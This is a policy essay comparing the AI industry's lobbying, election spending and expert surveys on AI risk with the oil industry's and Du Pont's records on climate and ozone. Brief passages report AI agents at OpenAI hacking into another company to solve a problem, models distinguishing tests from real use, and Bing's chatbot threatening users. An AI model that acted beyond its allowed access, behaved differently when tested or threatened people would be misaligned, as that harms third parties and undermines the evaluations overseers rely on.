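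Two of the three authors disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. This is not much reason to doubt the numbers, because other researchers had already applied the same scoring method to independent models. The word "private" is only partly accurate, since five of the 12 documents were published papers. Exxon's forecasts matched those of academic scientists, so the company knew roughly what any reader of the journals could have known and was not hiding a discovery. The records matter because they rule out the excuse that its executives were honestly confused.

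### The coalition against carbon limits

The oil industry fought climate policy alongside other industries, which outnumbered it in the Global Climate Coalition. The National Association of Manufacturers founded the coalition in 1989 with 16 member organisations, and two years later it had 79. According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up 45% of its membership on average, and oil and gas 15%, although a trade association represented all the big oil companies from the start.

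The Global Climate Coalition was founded partly in response to Hansen's testimony and the Montreal Protocol. Governments had just forced chemical companies to cut CFC production, and industries that emitted greenhouse gases feared they would be next, as The Intercept (2022) reports. Success on ozone therefore made climate change harder to address, because other companies learned from it to organise early. AI companies can learn from both cases.

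The coalition told Congress that the science was inconclusive, that cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to act too. According to a study it commissioned in 1989, a 20% cut in emissions would raise industry's power costs by 20%. The day before the IPCC presented its 1992 science assessment, the coalition held a press conference at which two sceptics said there was essentially no evidence for warming. A 1997 memo in the ClimateFiles archive was used to coordinate spokespeople against the Kyoto Protocol, as part of a campaign that industry paid for but presented as a grassroots movement.

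The coalition spent little on this work. Grist puts its budget at between $500,000 and $2 million a year, and Brulle found $8.3 million of spending in its tax records from 1994 to 2001. A campaign to manufacture doubt on this scale would be hard to see in an industry's total political spending.

Lobbying Congress cost far more. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated each sector's spending on climate lobbying from the share of its federal lobbying reports that contained terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade". The total for 2000 to 2016 was just over $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Environmental groups and renewable energy companies spent far less.

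Annual spending stayed below $50 million until 2006 and reached $362 million in 2009, the year the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions. The Senate never passed it. In Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, Brulle attributes the peak to the threat of a law, because companies spent most when Congress and the president both wanted one.

These totals include both supporters and opponents of climate legislation. Utilities that burned a lot of gas tended to lobby for the 2009 bill because they expected to gain from it, while utilities that burned coal lobbied against it. Some companies joined both a coalition that supported legislation and one that opposed it. Brulle cites a study in which Grumbach interprets this as hedging by companies that wanted no law but, if one was coming, wanted to help write it. They stopped lobbying for legislation once the threat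 of a law was gone.

Oil companies also had little else to sell. Kate Aronoff, a climate reporter, writes in The New Republic that a few fields, such as carbon storage, suited their skills. But no low-carbon product came close to replacing their income from oil.

### Du Pont changes sides

Du Pont's early resistance looked much like Exxon's. In 1975 it used newspaper advertisements to urge the public to wait for better evidence, and an industry group arranged for the British scientist Richard Scorer to tour the United States attacking Molina and Rowland's theory. In 1980 the EPA proposed to cap CFC production, and producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further rules.

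CFC makers had more basis for doubt than Exxon did. Molina and Rowland had published their theory, and for some years the evidence for it seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but lowered the estimate to 2–4% by 1984. A company that called for more research in 1984 was exploiting uncertainty, but it wasn't contradicting its own scientists.

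Du Pont looked for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when regulation began to seem unlikely. The candidates cost several times as much as CFCs, so no one would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production, and Du Pont called for a worldwide limit on emissions. Both positions were well short of a phase-out. On 4 March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs because he thought the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making them.

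Du Pont said it acted because of the science. In the 1970s the company had promised to act if CFCs were proved harmful, and on 15 March 1988 a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. The dates fit this explanation closely for 1988 but badly for 1986, when the cause of the Antarctic hole was still unknown.

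Regulation better explains the American CFC producers' change of position in 1986. An environmental group had sued the EPA to make it act, and the producers could foresee rules at home that their European rivals would escape unless a treaty bound them too.

In 1986 Du Pont had only a list of promising CFC substitutes, not the finished product that some environmentalists suspected it had. The company believed it could bring some of the compounds to market in about five years if the law guaranteed buyers. Du Pont could tolerate regulation because it expected to have substitutes, which regulation made worth developing.

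Du Pont probably acted in 1986 because it feared rules that would apply only in the United States, and in 1988 because of the new measurements, though the Senate had also approved the treaty only ten days before the company's 1988 announcement. Du Pont could afford both moves because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. This suggests that an AI company may accept binding rules before it has a safe product if it expects rules anyway and wants its competitors to face them too.

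### What AI companies spend in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. These differences make the companies hard to compare with one another, but they don't obviously explain why POGO's total is higher.

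AI firms have sharply increased their lobbying spending in recent years. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and $6 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta led them in the third quarter with $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

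By POGO's figure, the three companies are spending on lobbying at a rate of $30 million a year, about a twelfth of the 2009 peak in climate lobbying. The comparison is rough because Brulle counted every organisation that lobbied on climate, on either side, while the AI figure covers three companies' lobbying on any subject, including Nvidia's on 6G mobile networks. The timing is more informative than the amount. Climate lobbying surged when a law looked likely, and AI lobbying is growing while at least 99 AI-related bills are before Congress.

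Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they don't show whether the company supported or opposed a provision, or whether the lobbying worked. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic's list includes the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI's list includes copyright, oversight of AI safety, cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for competitors who share information.

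Companies' public positions on bills are more informative. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it became law. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government give companies regulatory relief in exchange for their collaboration.

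### Two committees in the 2026 elections

The same division appeared on a larger scale in the November 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, campaigned for opposite policies.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety |
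| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided in the count | 10 of 17 |
| The Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win counts are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. Its best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary. Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so money alone can't explain the result.

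Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. According to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races. One exception was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported state AI rules.

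Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the political arm of Public First, which supports AI regulation, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The fundraising contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

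His complaint is still partly right, because the committees' budgets leave out personal donations. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Some of this money may have had little to do with AI. Opponents of regulation also have the easier task. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters after the election, so 41 senators can block one.

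AI companies disagree publicly about regulation, unlike the members of the Global Climate Coalition. They are more like the utilities that split over the 2009 climate bill according to what each expected to gain. Whether Anthropic is also acting on expected gain depends on why its executives want regulation.

### Revenue, commitments and dependence

AI companies are becoming harder to restrain as they grow. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. The same article estimates OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, but Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so neither figure is certain. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion.

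Anthropic's spending commitments matter more than its revenue. It has promised to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure, about seven times investors' year-end revenue forecast of $74 billion, and is aiming for revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. A company in that position can survive stricter testing, but a pause of several years might ruin it. Du Pont risked about 2% of its revenue when it gave up CFCs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI.

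Aronoff thinks the most important difference between AI and oil is that the world does not depend on language models. The long closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed how quickly an economy suffers without fossil fuels, whereas almost everyone can remember life before chatbots. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, though customers may soon come to depend on a product whose sales triple in a year.

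AI companies also have something closer to a substitute than the oil companies had. They could keep selling today's models while holding back more powerful ones until they knew how to control them. A rule requiring this would leave most of their present revenue intact but take away the growth they need to pay for their data centres, so they would have good reason to resist it. They become entrenched by borrowing against that growth, so governments would find it easier to restrain them now than after they have built the data centres.

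### Why executives warn about their own product

The comparison with oil has a serious flaw, because the leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Capital Brief, *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*). In *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026) finds the AI and climate crises alike in most ways but not in this one. He illustrates the difference by asking readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

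Steffen suspects that some people in the field dwell on the worst outcomes to raise the value of their expertise or their shares. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, is blunter, calling fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Buyers who believe that a program could end civilisation will readily believe that it can do routine office work. Critics including the linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), think the warnings distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the tactic with the tobacco industry's. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies fill the debate with possible future dangers.

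Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He also shows that the executives' fears are older than their companies. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in technology, he was debating with other AI safety enthusiasts how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which would be surprising if warnings were such good marketing. Finally, Alexander argues that a plot of this kind would be stupid. NBC's exit poll supports him, since two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

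This is strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell software, but weaker evidence against the idea that a sincere belief has become useful to them. A person can fear AI for years, start a company because of that fear, and then find that the fear attracts investors and staff.

Statements by Anthropic's employees suggest that people there really believe AI is dangerous. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TheWrap reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the company, publicly agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low. Exxon's chief executives described the climate differently from its scientists, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and researchers say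 much the same thing about AI. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes.

Before the Paris summit in 2015, Shell, Saudi Aramco and other producers declared their support for an effective climate agreement. Many backed a global carbon tax that nobody had the means to introduce. In 2021 a few European companies published fairly plausible plans to scale back oil and gas, apparently because they feared governments would force them to, but most of those plans have since been dropped. Throughout, even the companies that seemed greener lobbied against rules they disliked. Aronoff sees the same pattern in Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models, made at a time when no such law is likely to pass. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the fear is sincere. She grants that Amodei may believe what he says, and that he and Altman have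 publicised the danger as oil executives never did. The same comparison could be made with the self-policing accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

Her comparison suggests testing whether a company supports rules that could actually pass and spends money on them. OpenAI does poorly on this test. Its chief executive has warned of extinction, but the company opposed SB 1047, and its president, Brockman, has financed the campaign against strict regulation with his own money. His donations are evidence about him rather than the company, though they fit a New Yorker account, quoted by Alexander, of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI. An adviser hired by Amodei proposed a coalition of AI developers to avert an arms race, and recalled that Brockman kept returning to "How do we raise more money? How do we win?"

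Anthropic has a better record. It endorsed a bill that became law and gave about $40 million to elect supporters of regulation. Advertising alone doesn't explain this well, because the money went to candidates who might restrict its products. Self-interest still could, because audits and reporting duties cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and rules that bind every developer would keep Anthropic's rivals from gaining an advantage by taking more risks. Du Pont wanted a treaty on CFCs for a similar reason, and the treaty still worked. Grumbach's finding about the 2009 climate bill suggests a better test than speculating about motives. If Anthropic is hedging, its support for regulation should fade when regulation becomes less likely.

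Bender's charge that companies use distant dangers to distract from present harms is harder to test. Anthropic's filings cover child safety and electricity bills as well as more distant dangers, but they don't show what the company asked for. If companies hoped to keep present harms out of the debate, they failed, since forty-three cities voted in November to restrict data centres.

### The missing documents

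The public knows about Exxon's private forecasts only because internal papers came out, 38 years after the first of them. In 1989 an outsider could read the Global Climate Coalition's testimony but could not compare it with what members' scientists were telling their managers. Outsiders can't see most AI companies' internal documents today, so they rely on leaks, resignation letters and recollections, which come mainly from people with strong views.

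Spending records are also incomplete. Lobbying reports exclude advertising and public relations, and American organisations may spend as much on these as on lobbying. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. It could run a campaign the size of the Global Climate Coalition's without anyone noticing. The coalition's highest annual spending, not adjusted for inflation, was about what Anthropic now spends on lobbying in a quarter.

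More documents may come out, because in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, asking about safety incidents and privacy policies. If the companies' internal estimates of the danger turn out to be much lower than their public warnings, Olson will have been right that they used fear as a sales pitch. If the documents instead show that managers knew of specific failures and told customers the systems were safe, the companies will look like Exxon, even though they publicly warned about extinction.

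## How far experts agree, and whether agreement brings action

Oil companies and their allies paid to make climate scientists look divided, presumably because they expected regulation to follow once the public saw that scientists agreed. People who hope a firmer consensus among AI researchers will move governments to act assume the same. The histories of climate change and ozone depletion support that assumption less than one might expect.

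### Counting climate papers

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes searched a database of journal articles for "global climate change" and read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. She counted three quarters of them as accepting that people are causing most of the recent warming, either because they endorsed that view openly or because they studied the effects of warming or proposed ways to limit it. The remaining quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and no paper rejected the view.

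John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2013. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on a seven-point scale, from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. Two people rated each abstract without seeing who had written it. About 66% of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, 33% endorsed human causes and 0.7% rejected them. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. Cook's team also asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate them, and 1,200 replied. They rated far fewer of their papers as neutral, but 97% of the rest again endorsed human causes.

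In 2021 Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. They found four that doubted that humans are causing climate change. When they searched all 88,125 for words that sceptics tend to use, they found 28 that doubted it. They put the consensus above 99% as a share of all papers, including those that took no position.

The main criticism of these counts is how they treat papers that state no position on the cause of warming. Cook's team left them out, while Lynas and his co-authors in effect counted them as agreement. Critics of Cook's paper counted only abstracts stating outright that people had caused most of the warming, and arrived at less than 1%. That standard is unreasonable, because someone writing about coral or carbon storage has no need to restate the cause of warming. But the critics are right that the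 97% figure covers only a minority of the abstracts, and that some of the endorsements were weak. The firmest result is that the rate of rejection was below 1% in all three studies.

The counts also measure agreement only about the cause of warming. They don't show how bad climate scientists expect it to get or which policies they think governments should adopt.

### Ozone science in September 1987

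Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without scientific agreement about the Antarctic ozone hole, the most alarming fact they faced. Scientists broadly accepted that CFCs would thin the ozone layer if production kept growing, but they disagreed about how much. The US National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate only three years earlier. None of the models behind these estimates had predicted the hole.

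In 1987 scientists had three competing explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. The first was that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone, after reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds made it far more destructive. The second was that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and no ozone was being destroyed. The third was that nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is most active were destroying it. To decide between them, NASA flew research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile in August and September. On 16 September, the day governments signed the protocol in Montreal, instruments on one flight recorded chlorine monoxide rising sharply where ozone fell. The delegates could not have seen this measurement, which became the best-known evidence for the chlorine explanation.

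The ozone treaty therefore did not require consensus on the hole. Nor has consensus on the cause of climate change been enough to stop emissions growing, even as the published literature, already nearly unanimous, became more so. Du Pont's decision to stop making CFCs and the full phase-out both followed the scientific panel's report of March 1988, so agreement does seem to have sped up a change that was already affordable. Similar agreement achieved less on climate, where the change was expensive.

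### What AI researchers expect

No one has produced a comparable count of papers on AI risk, and most AI papers wouldn't address it. The best evidence is a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest, came out in September 2026, but its survey was answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 answered. It then removed those it had invited by mistake.

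The most quoted question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects people to survive but lose all control over their future could therefore give a high probability.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
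| Median answer to the extinction question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines are as likely as not to outdo people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the respondents in 2024 said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders, who can usually trust an expert consensus, don't have one here.

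Some answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines taking over every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two events differ, but too little to explain the 56-year gap, and AI Impacts does not claim to know the reason for it. Answers about extinction vary less. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The results therefore support a statement such as "many researchers think the danger is real", but very little that is more exact.

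Nine out of ten people who received the 2024 invitation did not take part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method with data from 2023. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the questions on extinction. The best evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so can't have been campaigners, gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Still, Grace knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions, and an informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who declined.

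Self-selected audiences give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event a version of the same question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. The AI Impacts sample has a different bias, since it probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

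Researchers agree more about what to do than about the odds, but that agreement is limited. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but researchers were divided on which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have changed since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. However, the Cybernews survey was small and asked a different question from the 2024 one, so it can't establish a trend, and 48.5% of its respondents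 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

Most of them also worry about other harms before extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

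Much of the public underestimated how sure scientists were about climate change. With AI, the public is gloomier than the experts. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Telling people how worried AI researchers are would therefore not correct the kind of mistake that climate campaigners faced.

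### Facts and forecasts

Comparing the 97% consensus on climate with the split over AI is a little unfair, because the climate figure concerns the cause of warming that has already been measured, while the AI figure is a guess about machines that nobody has built. Climate scientists would probably also disagree widely if asked for the chance that warming will end civilisation.

The facts about present AI systems are much less contested. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and other developers soon reported similar incidents, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Experts disagree about what such incidents imply for more capable systems.

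The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, separates claims about present AI systems from predictions about future ones. Its second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than a hundred experts, reports as an observed fact that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less informative. It also says that present systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. The first edition described disagreement among experts about whether future systems will have those abilities. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely within several years, and others thought the chance modest but the harm grave enough to deserve attention.

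Engineers in other industries reduce this kind of disagreement by breaking a disaster into steps. In 1975 American regulators estimated the chance of a reactor accident by listing the component failures that could lead to one and multiplying their probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Experts therefore dispute both the scenarios and the numbers that go into them. European rules call for developers to use "state of the art" risk models, but experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

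Two reasonable people can reach very different estimates. If a catastrophe requires five independent steps, someone who gives each step a 50% chance puts the catastrophe at 3%, while someone who gives each step 80% puts it at 33%. The estimate also depends on how many routes to disaster exist. If there are ten independent routes, each with the first person's odds, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 27%. Small differences in these judgments, which no current experiment can settle, can produce much of the spread in the surveys. The estimates from public figures listed by Grey and Segerie differ even more, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

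Several of the best-known sceptical arguments are objections to a particular link in this chain. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a series of conditions, and that the disaster is averted if any one of them fails. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that designing a deadly virus is not enough, because someone must also assemble it in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in the same article that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing's objection is strong against today's systems but weaker against a hypothetical system much cleverer than any biologist,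 and the two men's real disagreement is about whether such a system will exist.

Other sceptics reject the numbers altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of such a risk is meaningless because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. This is a fair complaint about a bare figure like "10% within a decade", but it applies less to the forecasts that lead up to such a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, asks experts for specific predictions about AI, then checks how accurate they were. An estimate that the risk is negligible can't be checked against past cases either.

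Which number is right may also matter less than it seems. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% chance and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the chance far smaller. Even a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Another reader noticed that some low estimates may assume that governments will step in. If so, a politician who uses those estimates to argue against stepping in is arguing against what they assume.

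### When asking for evidence means delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating AI may never get it. Developers control most of the information. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so harms that only appear once millions of people use a system get less attention. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

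Casper and colleagues print three passages that question the evidence for a risk, black out the subjects, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are hard to tell apart. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain for drastic action. In 2024 members of Congress objected that California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, was about hypothetical risks.

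But similar wording doesn't make the arguments equally bad. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was playing down existing evidence. No one has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a person who asks for it isn't necessarily hiding anything. This is the best reply that defenders of evidence-based AI policy have. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of proof only where a policy is "highly committal". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to establish first what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Rules written before then may burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones.

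Casper and colleagues point out that five of Bommasani's group, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that regulation might affect and did not disclose them in the article. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it, just as the chief executives' financial interests don't refute their warnings about extinction.

The two sides are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label is the second. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing bans, but argue that it doesn't justify postponing requirements to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents, because these produce the missing evidence. Bommasani's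 group also favours a registry and incident reporting, but doesn't give regulators a definite role in either.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. In February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, partly for lack of empirical evidence, but the state has since moved in this direction with SB 53.

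Both environmental precedents began with requirements to gather evidence. The Vienna Convention committed countries to research on ozone, and they agreed to binding cuts within two and a half years. The reporting duties in the 1992 climate convention have produced better data over three decades, but emissions have kept rising. Such requirements can therefore lead to limits or replace them, and companies that want to avoid limits may well support them as a substitute. A law could reduce that danger by specifying in advance what a regulator must do if a test goes badly.

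### Whether sceptics are deniers

Yampolskiy has used the term "AI risk denier" since 2015. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he borrows from definitions of climate denial to define AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He thinks climate denial dangerously delayed government action and that AI risk denial could do the same. He also suspects that the two kinds of denial have similar motives, since people whose careers and shares depend on AI have reason not to believe it needs restraining.

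The definition requires a consensus, and the surveys don't show one about catastrophe. Yampolskiy relies on agreement within the AI safety community, but people mostly join that community because they are already worried. He replies that most AI researchers are not experts on safety, much as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put the emergency exits. That is a reasonable warning against measuring consensus by polling all AI researchers. But if only safety researchers count as experts, we learn little from their agreement that we couldn't have guessed from their choice of career.

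Nearly all the published literature on climate change accepts that humans are causing warming, but AI researchers are much more divided about the risk of catastrophe. About a quarter of them put it at 1% or less. LeCun's very low estimate and Yampolskiy's very high one are both extreme, but no measurement has yet shown either to be wrong.

Yampolskiy partly concedes the point. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss risks from existing systems, and calls doubt about future superintelligence scepticism, because nobody can test machines that don't exist. That distinction is sensible. Someone who claimed that AI agents had never broken out of a test would be denying a documented fact. But calling Narayanan or Xing a denier would be inaccurate, and would imply that worried researchers have stronger evidence than they do. If the evidence became much stronger, the label might become fair, as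 it did for climate. Similarly, a chemist could reasonably doubt that CFCs were destroying ozone in 1975, but hardly in 1995.

### An IPCC for AI

The IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own. Its authors state how confident they are in each finding, and governments then approve the summary line by line. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Commission on Frontier AI on this model. It would set out an agreed scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, inform the public and advise governments that lack their own experts. Ho and colleagues expect two main difficulties: a shortage of research to review and attempts by governments to politicise the results.

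They list the UN Environment Programme's ozone assessment panel as a precedent alongside the IPCC, and it may be the better one. Members of the Montreal Protocol have to review their controls regularly based on the panel's findings, so new science leads directly to a decision about limits. The IPCC reports to governments that set their own targets. An AI panel as good as the IPCC would still leave open what anyone must do when it finds something alarming.

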